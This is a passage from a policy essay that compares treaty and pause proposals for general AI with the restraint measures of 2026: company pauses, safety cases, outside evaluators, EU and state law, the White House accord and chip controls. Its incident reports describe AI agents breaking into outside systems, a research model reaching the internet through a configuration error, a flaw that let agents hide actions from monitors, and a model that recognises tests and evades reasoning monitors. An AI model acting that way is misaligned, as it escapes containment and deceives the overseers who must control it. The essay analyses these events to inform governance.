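| MIRI draft | Exempt, if it is narrow and small or gets special permission | Nothing automatically |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Allowed | Required in some form if the system acts by itself |
| ControlAI's licences | Allowed, with a licence above the thresholds | Could serve as the safety case |
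| Plan A | No separate treatment; the general ceiling applies | Nothing at first; provable AI is a hope for the end |

The MIRI draft would do little to restrict Dalrymple's grid controller. A network that balances power in one region would probably take far less than 10²² FLOP to train, so it would need no approval. A larger one could get the kind of exemption the draft offers for self-driving cars and medical technology. But it would qualify because it was narrow, so an uncertified controller of the same size would qualify just as easily. The treaty would protect the grid from future general AI but give the grid's operator no new reason to prove that the controller was safe.

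The draft treaties are harder to reconcile with using general AI to help build the controller. Both Dalrymple's plan and ARIA's current one rely on frontier models for proofs. Under the MIRI draft, engineers could keep using existing models but could not count on better ones. Read literally, ControlAI's ban on AI systems that develop other AI systems might forbid using a frontier model to train a verified controller. An exception for narrow products with independently checked proofs seems sensible, though it would also give developers a reason to describe ordinary AI research as verification.

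Plan A starts with restraint, which allows time to work on verified AI. In the best case, according to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI researchers in the guarded data centres replace today's systems with more mathematical ones that people can prove things about. This order is probably more realistic than expecting proofs to bring about restraint.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that some countries will refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade nearly every other country to join by offering access to chips and security promises, and to impose sanctions if necessary. They estimate that without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. Enforcement would be much easier because chip production is so concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips,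 and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A country outside the agreement would struggle to obtain large numbers of new chips. It could still use open models and old hardware, which is another reason this approach would become less effective as algorithms improve.

ARIA now hopes that society can defend itself instead. Scher and colleagues argue that at least one new technology will probably be too dangerous to defend against, and they suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defenders eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could gain the advantage first. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone but a weak one against funding it, since better defences would still be there if a treaty failed.

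Others worry about giving governments so much power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would make the rules for everyone, and governments could monitor data centres, track researchers and ban publications. The draft acknowledges that a government could abuse this, and suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time before the danger was near.

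Plan A would eventually go further by having governments give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other matters on which human conflict could be catastrophic. This would happen once researchers were confident that the systems were aligned, and people would keep control of ordinary policy. Plan A presents this as protection against coups and broken treaties. Governments would have to be extraordinarily sure of the alignment research before they agreed, because the decision would be hard to reverse.

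The lost benefits are harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt gives up useful AI, though people could keep using existing models and build new ones for medicine or transport. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that nearly everyone will still share in the rewards if the world waits until it can build general AI safely. That may be true if the halt lasts a few years, but if it lasts decades, many people alive today will die before it ends. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo answers that the world economy could still double every year under Plan A's slowdown. Promising such growth might make the deal easier to sell, but it would also make the next increase in the ceiling very hard to refuse.

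The strongest objection may be political. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a president who believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies, while one who did not would have no reason to make a deal with China. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations and research on verification, then adding confidential yearly reports on powerful systems, and only later setting binding limits. Governments could start on that without agreeing about superintelligence. But the early stages would not restrain anyone, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that each year of delay makes the final agreement harder to verify.

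## 2026: How far general AI has in fact been restrained

None of the draft treaties was in force by early December 2026, and no major power had capped training. Companies and governments had still taken some steps to restrain general AI. Many of these steps came after a summer in which AI agents at leading companies broke into outside computer systems without permission.

To compare these steps with what the plans for verified AI need, it helps to ask whether each measure binds developers who refuse to cooperate, whether it requires developers to give strong evidence of safety before training or running a system, and whether it reaches other countries. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture needed measures that bind unwilling developers and reach other countries, because a single outsider could have ruined it. Guaranteed-safe AI tries to supply the evidence of safety, but only from developers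 who choose to provide it.

### Pauses and the policies behind them

Early safety policies from AI companies set conditions for halting development if safeguards could not manage the risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such conditions in the three policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

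OpenAI had kept a similar exception since the previous year. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements as long as overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases those requirements on two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development.

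These exceptions are understandable, because in Dalrymple's game a developer does worst when it is the only careful one. But if every company promises to be careful only while its rivals are, a single careless developer frees all the others from their promises.

In August, OpenAI nevertheless paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI moved risky work into more isolated environments and expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

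In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

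Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

The pauses show that leading companies will give something up for safety. OpenAI stopped without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that break into other people's computers expose their owner to lawsuits. The bigger problem is that the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, whereas Kolly and Segerie thought the major companies would all have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Each company also paused on its own.

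OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents the decision as part of a system of safety reviews that runs from research to public release.

But withholding GPT-6.1 did not hold back the frontier for long, because OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety report, notes that the new model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity and is the first that OpenAI has released outside the company at the High level for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its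 written reasoning. OpenAI may well have fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1, and it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new model.

### Outside evaluators

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the industry. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and in September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

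Altman promised that evaluators would have the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

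Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee can investigate a suspicion in parts of the company that an assessment plan leaves out. The announced terms also give the evaluators access and a right to publish, but no power to stop a training run.

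Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four are true, they make a fairly good argument that a model is under control. OpenAI wants its own staff to write such arguments before training continues.

### Safety cases before training

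Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to training as well as release, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

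Under the guidelines, a developer should clean up its training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. It should also track whether models recognize tests, and set a level of recognition at which further work stops. The software that grades a model's answers should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide it. Developers should also use partly trained models to attack their own containment systems, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

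Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run. Any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

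Requiring a safety case comes close to guaranteed-safe AI in who has to make the argument and when. Under the older company policies, developers mainly had to act once a test had revealed a dangerous ability, and could continue if it found nothing. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the run should be safe, even if tests find nothing. Dalrymple and his colleagues want the same change.

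The automatic pause works like the runtime monitor in the grid example, except that a training run can simply stop without a backup controller. But pausing doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Under the monitoring rules it set in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within half an hour of spotting a concern. Staff then have another half hour to rule out a false alarm, and a fast agent could do a great deal in the full hour.

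The evidence is where the two approaches differ most. A safety case can rest on tests, and tests say little about very rare dangers. If the true chance of a dangerous action is p per run, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so a company would need about three million clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Those runs would also have to resemble real use. OpenAI warned on 3 December that passing its tests does not guarantee good behaviour in unusual situations, and that more capable models can notice signs of a test and change what they do (РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026)).

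Monitoring can make up for some of this, but it raises the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 includes a dangerous action and that the monitor misses 1% of these actions in tests. Ten million tasks would then include 10,000 dangerous actions, and the monitor would miss 100. If the model hides better in real work than in tests, and the monitor actually misses half, 5,000 would get through. A sound proof would have to cover a model that hides as well as it possibly can, whereas a safety case can argue that the model probably doesn't. That is a much weaker claim, and it is about a system that has become better at evading monitors.

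A safety case also doesn't need a world model or a mathematical specification, so it can cover a general model whose uses nobody can list in advance. This is why OpenAI could start using safety cases within weeks, while ARIA is still developing tools for narrow software. The tradeoff is that a safety case doesn't guarantee safety. Nothing in OpenAI's guidelines approaches level 8 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers, where they think a strong guarantee begins.

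Outsiders can check a proof certificate themselves, but OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company and can lower their own standards when a competitor gets ahead. The outside evaluators help, although for now they see only what their assessments require.

By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Before a model crossed a set threshold of ability, its developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

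OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

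A limit on perplexity, unlike a compute cap, would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. Developers could check perplexity throughout pretraining and stop at the limit. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which has driven much of the recent progress. OpenAI published its own models' figures to encourage a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

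### What the law requires

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI by fining companies or ordering them to withdraw a model. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to train a model.

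American states have passed weaker laws. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its own safety plan, but it is less useful if the plan was poor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the Californian and European rules to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internally used models that might get around human oversight. It mostly does not cover models still in training. This is a serious gap, because agents caused trouble in 2026 while companies were still training and testing them.

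Courts and regulators can also act after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. The threat of damages should make developers more careful, but it works best for harms that the developer, the victims and the courts all survive.

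In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory testing of the most capable models before release, to be carried out by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes OpenAI's condition that the centre should "not … approve or block deployments". OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A federal test would cover the whole country, but if it replaced state laws without giving anyone the power to refuse a release, governments could learn more about the models but have less control over them.

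### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly relied on promises. In June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach based on corporate self-policing.

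The companies that signed the accord agreed to monitor their models during training and release for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the board would review both findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also does not cover companies that didn't sign it.

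The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a weaker commitment on the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by the same day. These deadlines make the accord more useful than it first looked, because outsiders can at least see whether a company misses one. But an auditor could confirm that every control works as designed without knowing whether the design is good enough for the next model.

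Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, due to report around the beginning of February 2027. Part of its job is to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

### Chips and the talks with China

Trump has refused to slow AI development. After meeting Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington in September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led by a year or more and gave that lead as a reason not to share the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

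A lead that large could equally be a reason to pause. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when teams know each other's strength, a team with a bigger lead can take more precautions. If Trump is right, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead. If the lead is closer to the six months the MIRI team estimated in 2025, the same pause would use it up. Leaders who want to go faster can cite a large lead as evidence that they are winning, or a small one as a reason not to stop.

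At the September meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks in November. A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

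When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement is worthwhile, but none of the reported outcomes limits which AI systems either country may train.

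Chip export controls are the strongest American measure that reaches abroad. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

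The exemption shows that the rule is meant to hold back Chinese developers. A Chinese developer may find it harder to rent chips in Malaysia, but an American company can build a data centre there and train any model it likes. No developer has to show that its models are safe. Trump has also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Export controls can slow one country's AI development, and they give officials practice in tracking chips, which a treaty would need. They also make a treaty harder to negotiate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the leaders met, and Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal to limit computing is meant to make AI safer or to keep America ahead.

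### How much the incidents changed

The table applies the three questions to each measure.

| Measure | Binds a developer who refuses? | Strong evidence of safety first? | Reaches other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses and policies | No | No, the company decides what is enough | No |
| OpenAI's safety cases | No | Partly: an argument before reinforcement learning, but no proof | No |
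| EU rules | Yes, if it offers models in the EU | No, but it must assess risks | Yes, through access to the EU market |
| American state laws | Yes, within their scope | No: safety plans, incident reports and audits | Hardly |
| White House accord | No | No: audits of a company's own controls | No |
| Chip export controls | Yes | No | Yes, with an exemption for American companies |
| US–China talks | No | No | Two countries, with no limits on training |

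The measures that bind developers require little evidence, and the one requiring the most is not binding. An American company that had signed nothing could still legally train a model larger than any yet built without first showing that it was safe.

Even so, the politics changed considerably in six months. In June, OpenAI asked that government testers have no power to block a release. By December its leaders were proposing limits on superintelligence, hours after Amodei presented ideas for laws on the pace of development. Trump still opposed slowing development but had persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The next Congress may therefore be readier to pass a law, although Trump could veto it.

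The incidents probably caused much of the restraint, but not all of it. Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to them, and several of the state and European laws were under way before the summer. The incidents were also an unusually good argument for restraint, because they were alarming enough to embarrass the companies and happened to systems whose developers had been trying to contain them. In Dalrymple's game, a government that takes accidents more seriously has less reason to cheat on an agreement.

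The less hopeful reading is that the companies treated the incidents as security problems to fix and move on from. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks of its September incident, then released a model that was harder to monitor in some tests. Each time a company fixes a breach quickly and nothing terrible follows, its leaders may become more confident that they can handle the next one. They could come to see the race as safer even as the systems become more dangerous.

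The second reading better fits what companies have done, while the first fits what their leaders now say they would accept. These statements still matter because a legislator who wants a binding limit can quote them. But the leaders made them when nobody could hold their companies to a limit, and the companies have yet to back a specific law that would let a government stop one of their own training runs.
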